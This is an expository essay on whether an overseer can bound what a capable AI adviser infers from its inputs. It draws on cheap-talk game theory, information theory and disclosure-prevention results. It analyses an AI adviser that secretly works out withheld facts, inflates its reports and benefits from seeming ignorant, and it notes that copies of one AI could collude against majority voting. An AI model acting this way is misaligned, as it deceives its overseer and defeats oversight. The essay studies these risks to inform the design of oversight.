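# Whether an overseer can bound what a highly capable AI infers from its inputs

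## Why an overseer might want an adviser to know less

In designed ignorance, a person who needs advice decides what her adviser may learn and intends it to know nothing more about the matter. The idea comes from the economics of advice, a branch of game theory about decisions in which one party has the information and another has the authority. Economists have shown that an adviser with its own interests can be more useful when it knows less, because it has fewer chances to gain by lying. Anyone who controls what an AI adviser reads could try the same arrangement. Whether it would work depends on how well a highly capable AI can infer the missing facts from context and what it learned in training.

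The *overseer* is the person or body that receives the advice, makes the decision and controls what the adviser sees. The *adviser* gets some information and reports on it. Economists call the overseer the principal or the receiver, and the adviser the expert or the sender. The adviser's *bias* is the fixed distance between the action it wants and the action that is best for the overseer. Saying that an AI "wants" an action means only that it reports as though it ranked the possible actions in a certain way. The theory does not depend on where that ranking comes from.

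### Cheap talk

The advice is *cheap talk*, meaning that the adviser can give it without direct penalty and the overseer cannot check it. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides by Sobel (2007), states the condition formally: each party's payoff depends on the facts and the action taken, but not on the message. In costly signalling, by contrast, sending a message lowers the sender's payoff, by an amount that may vary with the facts. Verifiable disclosure adds the restriction that the sender can send only true messages. Because cheap talk has neither safeguard, the overseer should believe a message only if the adviser would have no reason to send it falsely.

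Game theorists make this precise by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, which always exists but is useless, the adviser's messages carry no information and the overseer ignores them. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) use its standard name, a "babbling equilibrium", and add that some games have no better equilibrium, for instance when the adviser wants the same action whatever the facts are. Advice can be informative only if the two parties want some of the same things.

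### A biased adviser that knows everything

A small model shows how much information an adviser with a given bias can convey. The *state*, θ, is a quantity equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that a project needs. The overseer takes an action *a*, and her loss is (*a* − θ)², the squared distance between her action and the state. The adviser's loss is (*a* − θ − 0.1)², so it always wants an action 0.1 higher than the one that is best for her. Both parties know all of this, and only the value of θ is in question.

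Without advice, the overseer's best choice is 0.5, the middle of the range. Her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833, which is the variance of a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 1. More generally, if she knows only that the state lies in an interval of length *w*, she picks the midpoint and her expected loss is *w*²/12.

If the adviser sees θ exactly, it cannot credibly report the number. If the overseer took reports at face value, an adviser that saw 0.5 would report 0.6. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would report 0.7, and it would offset any larger discount in the same way.

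A vaguer report can survive. Suppose the adviser says only whether the state is below or above some cutoff *x*. On hearing "below" the overseer picks *x*/2, and on hearing "above" she picks (1 + *x*)/2. An adviser that sees a state exactly at the cutoff has to be indifferent between the two reports, since otherwise an adviser that saw a state just to one side of the cutoff would switch. At the cutoff it wants *x* + 0.1, so that number must lie halfway between the two actions:

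*x* + 0.1 = *x*/2 + 1/4, which gives *x* = 0.3.

The two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser that sees 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "below". One that sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "above". Neither has a reason to lie. The overseer's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12, or about 0.0308.

A report with more than two intervals is impossible at this bias. At the border between two intervals of lengths *w*₁ and *w*₂, the overseer's two actions lie *w*₁/2 below the border and *w*₂/2 above it. The point halfway between them is therefore (*w*₂ − *w*₁)/4 above the border. The adviser is indifferent between the two actions at the border only if that distance equals the bias of 0.1, so each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range has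 length 1.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved the general result behind this calculation, and most later work on cheap talk starts from their paper. Under standard assumptions, in every equilibrium the adviser divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof; the theorem itself stands. With further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, and if they settle on that one, the overseer does better the closer their preferences are. The figure of 0.0308 therefore assumes that the parties reach the better equilibrium, since babbling remains possible and would give the overseer an expected loss of 0.0833.

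### The same adviser, told less

The overseer can do much better by changing what the adviser sees. Suppose she lets it learn only which fifth of the range holds the state (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4, and so on). The adviser's *signal* is what she lets it learn. If she believes its reports, she will take the midpoint of the fifth it names, so the available actions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

An adviser whose signal is the middle fifth expects the state to be 0.5 on average, so with squared losses it would prefer an action of 0.6. A truthful report leads to 0.5 and naming the next fifth up leads to 0.7, so both miss by 0.1 and are equally good for the adviser. The model assumes that it tells the truth when tied. Any larger exaggeration overshoots by more, and any understatement moves the action the wrong way. The same comparison holds in every fifth except the top one, where there is no higher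 fifth to report. The overseer's expected loss falls to 0.2²/12, about 0.0033, which is roughly a ninth of her loss with a fully informed adviser.

The tie is a convenience, and the result does not depend on it. With quarters instead of fifths, the next action up is 0.25 away. Exaggerating would miss the adviser's target by 0.15, while telling the truth would miss it by 0.1, so the adviser strictly prefers honesty. The loss is then about 0.0052.

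The fully informed adviser could distort its report by the small amount it wanted. An adviser that knows only which fifth of the range the true value is in can't lie by so little, because its smallest lie moves the overseer's action by 0.2, twice its bias.

This also determines how much the overseer should let the adviser know. An adviser told only which half of the range contains the state reports truthfully, and the overseer's loss is about 0.0208, compared with 0.0308 when the adviser knows the state exactly. Telling it which third, quarter or fifth contains the state reduces the loss further at each step. With sixths, the adviser stops reporting truthfully, because the next action up is only 0.167 away and exaggerating brings the overseer's action closer to the one the adviser wants. In *Imperfect Information and Credible Communication*, Fischer and Stocken (2001) showed that, in general,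 the quality of the information communicated in this game is highest when the adviser's own information is imperfect. They had in mind a stock analyst who tells investors what a firm is worth.

An overseer with a biased, well-informed adviser can also hand over the decision instead of asking for advice. In the model, the adviser would then choose θ + 0.1 every time, and the overseer would lose exactly 0.1², or 0.01. That is less than the overseer loses by listening to a fully informed adviser, and Dessein (2002) showed that delegating is generally better when the two sets of preferences are not too far apart. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, found that the ranking reverses once the overseer can limit what the adviser knows. In the model, limiting the adviser's knowledge reduces the loss to 0.0033, a third of the loss from delegating, and the overseer still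 makes the decision.

| Arrangement | Overseer's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| Advice from an adviser that sees the state | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| An adviser that sees the state makes the decision | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Advice from an adviser that sees only the fifth | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |

The last column shows that if the adviser cannot have the decision, it too is better off knowing only the fifth. Its loss is then 0.0133 instead of 0.0408, because the vagueness of its advice was hurting both sides. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives a similar example without squared distances. A dealer has a work of art that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or a bad fake. The buyer gains 1 from an original and loses 5 on a fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling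 an original or a good fake and loses 5 on a bad fake, because it will be discovered and ruin her reputation. A dealer who can tell all three apart would vouch for good fakes as well as originals, so the buyer expects to lose and never buys. A dealer who can recognize a fake but cannot judge its quality would rather not sell any fakes, since she would lose on average. She can therefore say truthfully whether the piece is an original, the buyer can believe her, and each of them expects to gain 1/3. In games of this type, where the overseer has two possible actions, any limit on the adviser's information that makes the adviser better off leaves the overseer at least as well off.

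### What the overseer has to control

Ivanov calls the overseer's instrument informational control and defines it as "restricting the precision of the expert's information (without learning its content)". The overseer has to be able to choose how much the adviser finds out without finding it out too. If she could look up the right fifth herself, she would have no use for the adviser.

Ivanov (2015), in *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk*, gives the example of a legislature that must set the budget for a weapon. The right budget depends on the highest temperature at which the weapon works. The military can test this, but it wants a larger budget than the legislature does. The legislature can still set the temperature of each field test, and from each test the military learns only whether the weapon's limit is above or below that temperature. Similarly, an overseer with an AI adviser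 might have a simple program read records she has no time to read and give the AI only a coarse summary.

The proofs assume that this control is complete. The overseer knows and sets what the signal can reveal, and the adviser has no other source of information. Valsecchi's (2018) survey of the field, *Learning from Experts*, lists the usual assumptions. Both parties know what kind of observation the adviser makes, they agree on how likely each observation is in each state of the world, and both know that they agree. The overseer does not see the observation, but she knows exactly what the adviser could have learned from it. Without that knowledge, she could not work out which reports to believe. In the fifths example, she trusts the report "0.4 to 0.6" because she has done the adviser's calculation and found that, with that signal, the adviser gains nothing by lying.

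Economists have extended informational control to several rounds of advice, though this requires more of the overseer. Ivanov's 2013 paper lets her choose a new test after each report and shows that she can then learn the state perfectly. His 2015 paper fixes the tests in advance: the adviser learns whether the state is above a high cutoff, then a slightly lower one, and so on down. When an adviser with an upward bias learns that the state is above the current cutoff, it can do no better than say so, because its earlier reports have ruled out every higher action. With the bias and the even spread assumed above, his formula implies that the overseer can learn any state between 0.4 and 1 as precisely as she likes. The advantage over a single round of advice grows without limit as the bias shrinks. *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control*, a later note, says that such constructions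 "rely on very demanding assumptions" about the overseer's power to change the adviser's information partway through. For small biases, it gives a scheme in which the overseer learns the state fully while controlling only the first signal.

Ivanov notes that an adviser that already knows privately whether the state is above or below some level can make the 2013 scheme fail completely, while the same knowledge leaves the adviser's incentives in the 2015 scheme unchanged. The damage therefore depends on both the scheme and what the adviser knows. But Ivanov considers only one specific piece of prior knowledge, and an AI trained on a large part of the world's text has a great many.

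### The argument against designed ignorance

Suppose the overseer in the budget example uses an AI adviser. She wants it to know which fifth holds the project's true needs, and she keeps the exact figure from it. That figure is the *withheld fact*. To give useful advice on anything else about the project, the AI also has to read the staffing plan, the delivery dates and some of the correspondence. It knows from training what similar projects have cost. The argument against relying on its ignorance has four premises:

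1. The advice is honest only because the adviser knows no more than its signal.
2. The withheld fact has ties to things that the adviser receives or already knows.
3. A highly capable AI can work the fact out from those ties.
4. The overseer cannot tell whether it has done so.

Therefore the overseer cannot enforce designed ignorance.

The first premise follows from the model, in which an adviser that knew it was near the top of its fifth would do better to name the next fifth up. The premise would fail for an AI that reported truthfully regardless of what it stood to gain, but an overseer who was sure she had such an AI would have no reason to keep it ignorant. The premise can also fail in part, as the 2015 scheme shows, when the arrangement happens to work despite the particular thing the adviser knows.

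The second premise depends more on the case at hand than on the AI. Most facts that an overseer would want to hide are connected to other facts, unlike a number drawn at random and stored apart from everything else, which is easy to hide. A project's cost, for example, leaves traces in its staffing and schedule. The AI can interpret those traces using its *side knowledge*, meaning everything it knows from elsewhere that bears on the withheld fact.

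The third premise is the first that depends on how capable the system is. A weak system might learn no more from the file than the overseer intended, while a strong one might use the same file to estimate the figure closely. Experiments are also most informative about this premise, because a researcher can remove a fact from what a system reads, or from its training data, and measure how often the system recovers it.

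The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, that the overseer cannot see whether her adviser has worked out the figure. If she could see that it had, she would treat its reports as those of a fully informed adviser, or redesign the signal and try again. If she cannot, she goes on believing reports she should no longer trust.

The conclusion is compatible with a particular AI remaining ignorant of a particular number, but the overseer would have no grounds for relying on that ignorance. The argument is also strongest when "work the fact out" means something close to certainty, and inference is usually a matter of degree. An AI that narrows the state from a fifth of the range to a tenth has learned something the overseer did not intend, but it still does not know the figure. If she could establish a limit on how far the AI can narrow the range, she might be able to design her signal around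 that limit without needing the adviser to be perfectly ignorant.

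## What a hidden inference does to the advice

According to the first premise, the advice is honest only because the adviser knows no more than its signal contains. We can test this in the budget example by keeping the bias at 0.1 and the signal at one fifth of the range, letting the adviser infer more than its signal contains, and recomputing the losses. The result depends on whether the overseer knows what the adviser has learned.

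### When the overseer does not know

Suppose the adviser has worked out the exact state, but the overseer believes the adviser knows only which fifth the state is in. She still takes the midpoint of whichever fifth it names, so the adviser can choose among five actions, and it picks the one closest to θ + 0.1. If the state is 0.43, its preferred action is 0.53, and it truthfully names the middle fifth. If the state is 0.57, its preferred action is 0.67, so it names the next fifth up. In general, it tells the truth in the lower half of each fifth and overstates in the upper half, except in the top fifth, where it has nothing higher to name.

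| State | Action the report leads to | Part of overseer's loss | Part of adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 0.0113 | 0.0053 |

Each entry is the squared error added up over that stretch of states. In the second row, the overseer's action exceeds the state by 0 to 0.2, which contributes 0.2³/3. Her expected loss is now 0.0113, more than three times the 0.0033 she thinks she is getting. The adviser overstates in 40% of cases, and her action is on average 0.08 too high. She would have lost slightly less, 0.0100, by letting the adviser decide.

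The adviser can do this without knowing the exact state. Suppose it has inferred only one extra bit, whether the state lies in the lower or upper half of its fifth. In the lower half of the middle fifth, it expects 0.45 and wants 0.55, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7, so it reports truthfully. In the upper half, it expects 0.55 and wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.7, so it names the next fifth up. A fully informed adviser would make the same reports, so in this example both losses are as large as they are with complete knowledge.

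A much weaker hint can harm the overseer even more. Suppose the adviser learns only whether the state is in the lowest hundredth of its fifth. The state is nearly always above that hundredth, and in the middle fifth the adviser's estimate then rises from 0.5 to 0.501. The adviser now wants 0.601, which is slightly closer to 0.7 than to 0.5, so it exaggerates almost every time it can. The overseer's loss rises to about 0.035, although the adviser gains almost nothing.

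The fifths are this fragile because they leave the adviser indifferent between truth and exaggeration, and wider intervals avoid this. With equal intervals of width *w*, the adviser reports truthfully as long as its estimate is no more than *w*/2 − 0.1 above the middle of its interval. That margin is zero for fifths, 0.025 for quarters and about 0.067 for thirds. An overseer who expects some inference can therefore accept a larger loss and use a coarser signal to gain this margin. But no such margin covers exact knowledge, which can put the estimate as much as *w*/2 above the middle.

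### When the overseer knows

Now suppose she finds out that the adviser sees the exact state. When it names the second fifth, 0.2 to 0.4, she can work out that the state is really between 0.1 and 0.3, so her best action is 0.2 rather than 0.3. If she revises all five actions this way, they become 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.85.

The adviser responds by inflating its reports further, and the overseer discounts them again. After her second revision, the adviser stops using the lowest report, because even at a state of 0 it prefers the action that follows the next report up. It drops a second report after her fourth revision and a third after her eighth. Two reports remain, and the cutoff between them settles at 0.3, which returns the overseer to the two-report equilibrium for a fully informed adviser.

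So in this example she loses more by knowing (0.0308) than by being fooled (0.0113), because she can't commit herself in advance. If she could bind herself to take the midpoint of whatever fifth the adviser named, she would lose only 0.0113 even if she knew exactly what it was doing. But once she has heard a report, it is in her interest to discount it, and the adviser can predict this before it reports.

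The ranking holds only if she insists on making the decision herself. If she can delegate it, knowing helps her a little. The ranking also depends on the squared losses, which penalize small overstatements only lightly. In the art-dealing example, a dealer who secretly learns to tell good fakes from bad ones will vouch for the good fakes too. A buyer who still trusts the dealer loses 4/3 on average, while one who knows about the dealer's expertise stays away and loses nothing. The dealer's expected gain is 2/3 if her expertise stays secret, twice what it is if she lacks that expertise.

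The case where the overseer knows of a partial inference falls between the extremes. If she knows that the adviser can tell which tenth of the range contains the state, there is an equilibrium with three reports, covering intervals of length 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. An adviser that knows only the tenth can't fine-tune its lies as well as one that sees the exact state, so each interval needs to be only 0.2 longer than the one below it, rather than 0.4. The overseer's loss in this equilibrium, the best one based on intervals, is (0.1³ + 0.3³ + 0.6³)/12, or about 0.0203.

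| What the adviser knows | What the overseer believes it knows | Overseer's loss | Adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifth | The fifth | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| The tenth, or the exact state | The fifth | 0.0113 | 0.0053 |
| The tenth | The tenth | 0.0203 | 0.0303 |
| The exact state | The exact state | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |

### The gain from seeming ignorant

The adviser's loss is 0.0053 when it has expertise the overseer does not suspect, 0.0133 when it is really ignorant, and 0.0408 when the overseer knows it is an expert. It therefore does best when it works out the withheld fact and the overseer believes it has not. This incentive comes from the same bias of 0.1 that led her to limit its information, and it requires no hostility towards her.

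Asking the adviser what it knows does not help, because its answer is also cheap talk. Whether or not it has worked out the state, the adviser would prefer the overseer to believe that it knows only which fifth the state lies in.

An adviser that really is ignorant also has this problem if the overseer thinks it might know the state. When she hears "0.4 to 0.6", she will take an action slightly below 0.5, and she will also lower her action for "0.6 to 0.8". The adviser was previously indifferent between reporting truthfully and exaggerating, so it now does better by exaggerating, and the arrangement fails even though nobody has inferred anything. With quarters instead of fifths, truthful reporting can survive a small doubt but not a large one. Designed ignorance therefore works only if the adviser is ignorant and the overseer has good reason to think so.

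Economists have found some ways to get honest reports from an adviser that knows everything. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) blurs what the decision-maker sees without limiting what the adviser knows. In its example, an executive must decide whether to close a branch, which is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and wants it open either way. The executive can see whether he buys new equipment, which he would rather do only if the branch is viable. If she sees his choice directly, he buys the equipment even when the branch is failing, to make it look viable, so she learns nothing and decides correctly 2/3 of the time. If a neutral intermediary watches him instead, it can always report "fine" when he buys the equipment and report "bad" half the time and "fine" otherwise when he doesn't. The manager of a failing branch is then just willing not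 to buy the equipment, and the executive decides correctly 5/6 of the time.

The intermediary has the same effect as a commitment, because the executive cannot exploit information she never sees. Whitmeyer proves that blurring the information in this way is as good as full commitment in a broad class of games where the decision-maker has two possible actions. The proof does not cover a budget that can take any value. Also, the manager's choice in his example has consequences for the manager himself, whereas plain advice has none for the adviser.

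Another method uses several advisers. Arieli and colleagues point out that with three or more equally informed advisers, the receiver can follow the majority. No adviser can then gain by lying alone, because the others would outvote it. The result does not rule out advisers gaining by lying together, which is a serious gap if they are copies of one AI system.

### Designing for knowledge the designer cannot see

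Several branches of economics study a designer who is unsure what someone else knows. They differ in whose knowledge is uncertain, which determines how much of each an overseer can apply.

The models closest to the overseer's problem are those in which the adviser acquires information in secret. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) lets the adviser choose how finely to learn the state, with a larger deduction from its payoff for finer learning. He shows that the adviser tells the overseer everything it has learned in every equilibrium where it does not randomise over how much to learn. The adviser learns only distinctions that it means to pass on, because if it were going to send the same message in two situations, it could have avoided the deduction for distinguishing them and obtained the same action.

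This restores honesty but does little to improve the decision. Pei works through the same model as the budget example, with a cost of learning equal to *c* times (1 − the sum of the cubed interval lengths), so that the cost of information is proportional to its value to a decision-maker. Neighbouring intervals must then differ in length by 4*b*/(1 − 12*c*), where *b* is the bias. As *c* approaches zero, the difference approaches 4*b*, or 0.4 in the example, just as for a fully informed adviser. Raising *c* makes the intervals more unequal, and no informative advice is possible when *c* is between 0.05 and about 0.117. Above that range, informative advice is possible again, with the longer interval at the bottom, until *c* exceeds 1/6. The difference in length is never less than 0.4, whatever the value of *c*, so the overseer never does better than 0.0308, even though the adviser hides nothing.

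Pei's theorem also assumes that the adviser starts with no superior knowledge and has no other use for what it learns. An AI trained on the records of similar projects violates the first assumption, and one that reads the staffing plan to answer other questions violates the second.

Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, give the adviser a cruder way to learn. It pays for a number of trials, each of which succeeds with a probability equal to the state, and sees how many succeed. In one version, the overseer observes how many trials the adviser ran, but not the results, and can threaten to ignore it if it ran the wrong number. In the other version, she observes neither and interprets every message as though the adviser had run the number of trials she expects, so an adviser that has secretly run more can still only choose among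 the same few actions. Argenziano et al. call this the "inflexibility of the equilibrium language".

The five recommendations in the budget example are inflexible in this way. A fully informed adviser would lose nothing if it could choose any action, but with only five available it still loses 0.0053. This reduces its gain from secret learning but doesn't eliminate it. Learning which tenth of the range the state lies in, rather than only which fifth, reduces the adviser's loss by 0.0080 (0.0133 − 0.0053), as does learning the exact state. The original arrangement would therefore survive if making the inference added more than 0.0080 to the adviser's loss, and would collapse if it added nothing.

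Argenziano and colleagues model an adviser whose information is unknown to the overseer. She can't see how many trials the adviser ran, but she can deduce the number from what trials cost. To do the same with an AI, she would need to know what resources each inference takes and whether the AI makes some inferences anyway in the course of other work. Argenziano and colleagues also prove that any outcome the two parties can achieve when the adviser says how much it has learned, they can also achieve with the overseer ignoring those statements.

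*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender that learns in secret but has only a limited ability to misreport its findings. This model would suit an overseer who could check part of what the AI tells her, since the AI's advice would then no longer be pure cheap talk.

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, characterise all the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when the players see certain given signals and any of them may also see additional ones. An analyst can search this set for the worst outcome without guessing what the extra signals are. In principle this covers an adviser, once someone has adapted the method from games with simultaneous moves to advice followed by a decision. However, only the outside analyst is ignorant of what kinds of extra signals the players receive. Within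 each equilibrium, the players correctly understand this about one another. The method therefore covers an overseer who knows that the adviser is better informed than intended, but not a fooled overseer who believes otherwise.

Robust persuasion is the study of how to design signals for people who may have other sources of information. In *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, Dworczak and Pavan (2022) propose that the designer first keep only the signals with the best worst-case result, then pick from those the one that does best if her own guess about the environment is right. They illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge who convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. The standard solution brings the judge to exactly 2/3. If a witness then occasionally revealed that the crime was a felony, the probability of guilt in all the other cases would fall to just under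 2/3, and the judge would acquit nearly every time. The prosecutor guards against this by always revealing innocence, even though she loses some convictions that way if no witness appears.

The hint about the lowest hundredth has the same effect on the fifths, which also depend on a tie. But the rule only partly carries over to an adviser. In Dworczak and Pavan's framework, the uncertainty is about the receivers, who see the signal and then act. In designed ignorance, the adviser sees the signal, and its "action" is to make a report. The framework fits if the overseer commits to a fixed response to each report, because choosing a report then amounts to choosing an action. If she can still reinterpret what she hears, the adviser's best report depends on how she will read it, and the framework no longer fits.

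With her responses fixed, she can compare two schemes by their worst cases. Under the scheme that uses fifths, her loss is 0.0033 if the adviser knows only its signal, but about 0.035 after the wrong hint. In the second scheme, she tells the adviser only whether the state is below or above 0.3 and responds with 0.15 or 0.65. The adviser then has no reason to lie, whatever it infers, and her loss stays at 0.0308. A designer who puts the worst case first would prefer this scheme. But she would get the same outcome from an adviser that openly knew everything, so in the second scheme she gains nothing by limiting what the adviser knows.

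Most other work on robustness also concerns the receiver's knowledge. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the sender does not know the receiver's initial beliefs and infers them from how similar people have acted. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) shows that some cheap-talk equilibria fail if the receiver has even a trace of private information. In designed ignorance the receiver is the overseer, so this result is a warning about what she might know and does not address what the adviser might have inferred.

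### If the AI has no bias

If developers could reduce the adviser's bias to exactly zero, they could do that instead of worrying about inference. All this trouble would disappear, and anything more the adviser worked out would make the decision better.

A small bias also does much less harm than a large one. At a bias of 0.01 instead of 0.1, a fully informed adviser can sustain seven reports, and the overseer loses 0.0033 without restricting the adviser's information, the same loss that fifths gave at the larger bias. If she restricts the information to fiftieths, she loses only 0.00003, and a hidden inference of the exact state raises this to about 0.00013. An overseer who would accept a loss of 0.0033 could therefore reduce the bias to 0.01 instead of restricting what the adviser knows.

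But she has to know that the bias is small. Suppose she divides the range into fiftieths for an adviser whose bias is still 0.1. Even if it knows nothing beyond its signal, it will name an interval five steps too high whenever the range allows, and she will lose about 0.0093, nearly as much as she would by delegating. Uncertainty about the adviser's preferences can do even more harm. According to Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) found that it rules out any informative communication in a model with several dimensions. An overseer who considers designed ignorance usually faces this uncertainty, because she wants to limit the AI's knowledge when she can't verify its preferences.

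How small the bias must be also depends on how much the adviser knows. In the model with trials, Argenziano and colleagues show that an adviser with *n* trials can report its results in full only if its bias is at most 1/(2(*n* + 2)). This limit is 0.1 for three trials and about 0.005 for a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero as the adviser learns more.

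## Why background knowledge rules out guaranteed ignorance

In the budget example, the overseer's losses grew once the adviser knew more than its signal, so she would like a guarantee that it can infer nothing about the withheld figure from the file she hands over. Such a guarantee will probably be hard to get because, by the second premise, the withheld fact is connected to things the adviser receives or already knows. Since the 1970s, statisticians and cryptographers have studied the similar problem of how to publish useful figures about a population without revealing facts about the people in it. They found that no guarantee can hold against every reader, because the publisher does not control what readers already know.

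### Three meanings of "what the AI learns"

"The AI learns nothing about the budget from this file" can mean three things:

- The file by itself contains no information about the figure, so a reader with no background would be no wiser.
- The file adds nothing to what this AI already knew.
- After reading the file, the AI still has no idea of the figure.

The adviser's incentive to exaggerate depends on what it believes when it reports, but the overseer can usually inspect only the file.

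Information theory gives each meaning a number. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity, written H, measures how uncertain it is, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among *n* equally likely values has log₂ *n* bits. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If F is the withheld fact and X is the input, then

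I(F; X) = H(F) + H(X) − H(F, X),

where H(F, X) is the entropy of the two taken as a pair. Polyanskiy and Wu give this formula in their lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. If the two quantities are unrelated, the pair is as uncertain as both of them separately, and the mutual information is zero. If the budget figure is one of 100 equally likely values, its entropy is about 6.6 bits. Telling the adviser which fifth of the range contains it conveys 2.3 of them.

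Now let K be the adviser's side knowledge. I(F; X) measures what the file contains by itself. What it adds for this adviser is I(F; X | K), the same quantity computed for someone who already has K. Everything the adviser has to go on is the sum of what it knew before and what the file added:

I(F; X, K) = I(F; K) + I(F; X | K).

These averages are a poor guide to harm. Learning which half of its fifth the state is in gives the adviser one bit. The hint about the lowest hundredth of each fifth gives only 0.08 bits on average, yet it left the overseer with about three times the loss. A bound in bits is therefore useful to her only if it is close to zero or she has also worked out which inferences would change the adviser's reports.

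### Why a limit on the input is not enough

One theorem seems to favour the overseer. Suppose the adviser computes some conclusion Z from the input and nothing else, perhaps with the help of random choices. The *data processing inequality* states that

I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; X).

A more capable reader may extract more of the information in the file, but no reader can extract more than the file contains. If the adviser had only the file, the overseer could measure the file's contents once and be safe against an adviser of any ability.

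This limit does not hold for an adviser with side knowledge. Suppose the withheld fact is a single bit, equal to 1 if the budget figure is in the upper half of its fifth and 0 if it is in the lower half. Someone tosses a fair coin to get a second bit, the key, and writes in the file only the *exclusive or* (⊕) of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An adviser who sees only a 0 in the file knows that the bits are both 0 or both 1, which are equally likely, so the chance that the figure is in the upper half is still 50%. The key alone doesn't reveal the withheld bit either, because it is just the result of a coin toss. But an adviser who sees the file and already knows the key can recover the withheld bit with certainty.

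So I(F; X) = 0 and I(F; K) = 0, but I(F; X, K) = 1. The data processing inequality still holds. Because the adviser draws its conclusion from the file and the key together, the limit that applies is I(F; X, K), which the overseer cannot calculate without knowing what the adviser knows.

Background knowledge can also make a file less informative than it looks, if the AI already knew the fact it contains. The table compares the three measures for one withheld bit.

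| File and side knowledge | In the file alone | Added for this AI | What the AI has in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| File states the bit; AI knew nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| File states the bit; AI already knew it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| File has the bit ⊕ key; AI lacks the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File has the bit ⊕ key; AI has the key | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| File is unrelated; AI already knew the bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI can learn from the file without being certain of the key. If it can guess the key correctly 90% of the time, it will also guess the withheld bit correctly 90% of the time, and the file then gives it about 0.53 bits of information about that bit.

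Ordinary comparisons work in much the same way as an exclusive or. A project manager might write in an email that the new system will cost 10% more than the department's last one. A reader who doesn't know the earlier price learns little about the new cost, but an AI that read the department's published accounts in training can work it out.

The two halves can also be in different documents in the same file, so an overseer who finds no connection to the withheld figure in any single document has not shown that the whole file is safe.

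### Dalenius's definition of disclosure

In 1977 the Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a definition of disclosure for agencies that publish statistics. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), which he helped to write, reprints it almost word for word. A disclosure occurs if some value for a person can be determined more accurately with the published statistics than without them, even if that person did not take part in the survey.

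The report already treats outside knowledge as part of the problem. In one example, a table shows that 36 people in a state receive an average monthly benefit of $190. A reader who knows that the legal maximum is $190 can conclude that all 36 receive exactly $190. If the maximum is $192, the reader can still conclude that each person receives at least $120, because even if the other 35 received the maximum, the last would need $120 to bring the average up to $190. How much the same table discloses therefore depends on the legal maximum, which is published elsewhere.

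An obvious goal, given Dalenius's definition, is to publish statistics that disclose nothing in his sense. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology advised against requiring this because it would end a large proportion of the releases agencies were making. Computer scientists still took up the goal later, under Dalenius's name, and asked whether any method could achieve it. In the notation above, the goal requires I(F; X | K) = 0 for every K a reader might have. An overseer who wants a file that is safe whatever her adviser knows is asking for the same thing.

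### The impossibility theorem

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that a useful database cannot meet this goal. In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The remark reveals little to a person who doesn't know that average, but anyone who also reads the database learns her height. Dwork's *Differential Privacy* (2006), which contains the first version of the theorem, points out that this happens whether or not she is in the database.

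The proof turns the example into a recipe that works for nearly any useful output. It relies on the *one-time pad*, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length, bit by bit, using the exclusive or. To anyone without the key, the result looks like random noise. Dwork and Naor use the database's own useful output as the source of the key:

1. The output lets readers learn the answers to some questions, which they could not have predicted. Call this string of answers *w*. In the example, it is the average height.
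2. There is also a secret *y* about the database, *ℓ* bits long, which the output does not reveal by itself.
3. Someone who knows the database condenses *w* into *ℓ* bits that are very nearly random. Call these *r*. The tool for this is a *randomness extractor*, a function that concentrates the unpredictability of a long string into a shorter one with the help of a random seed *s*.
4. The same person writes down *s* and *y* ⊕ *r*. This is the side information.
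5. A reader who has only the side information sees a seed and what look like random bits. A reader who also has the output learns *w*, computes *r* from *w* and *s*, and uses it to decode *y*.

The output and the side information are each harmless alone, as the file and the key were.

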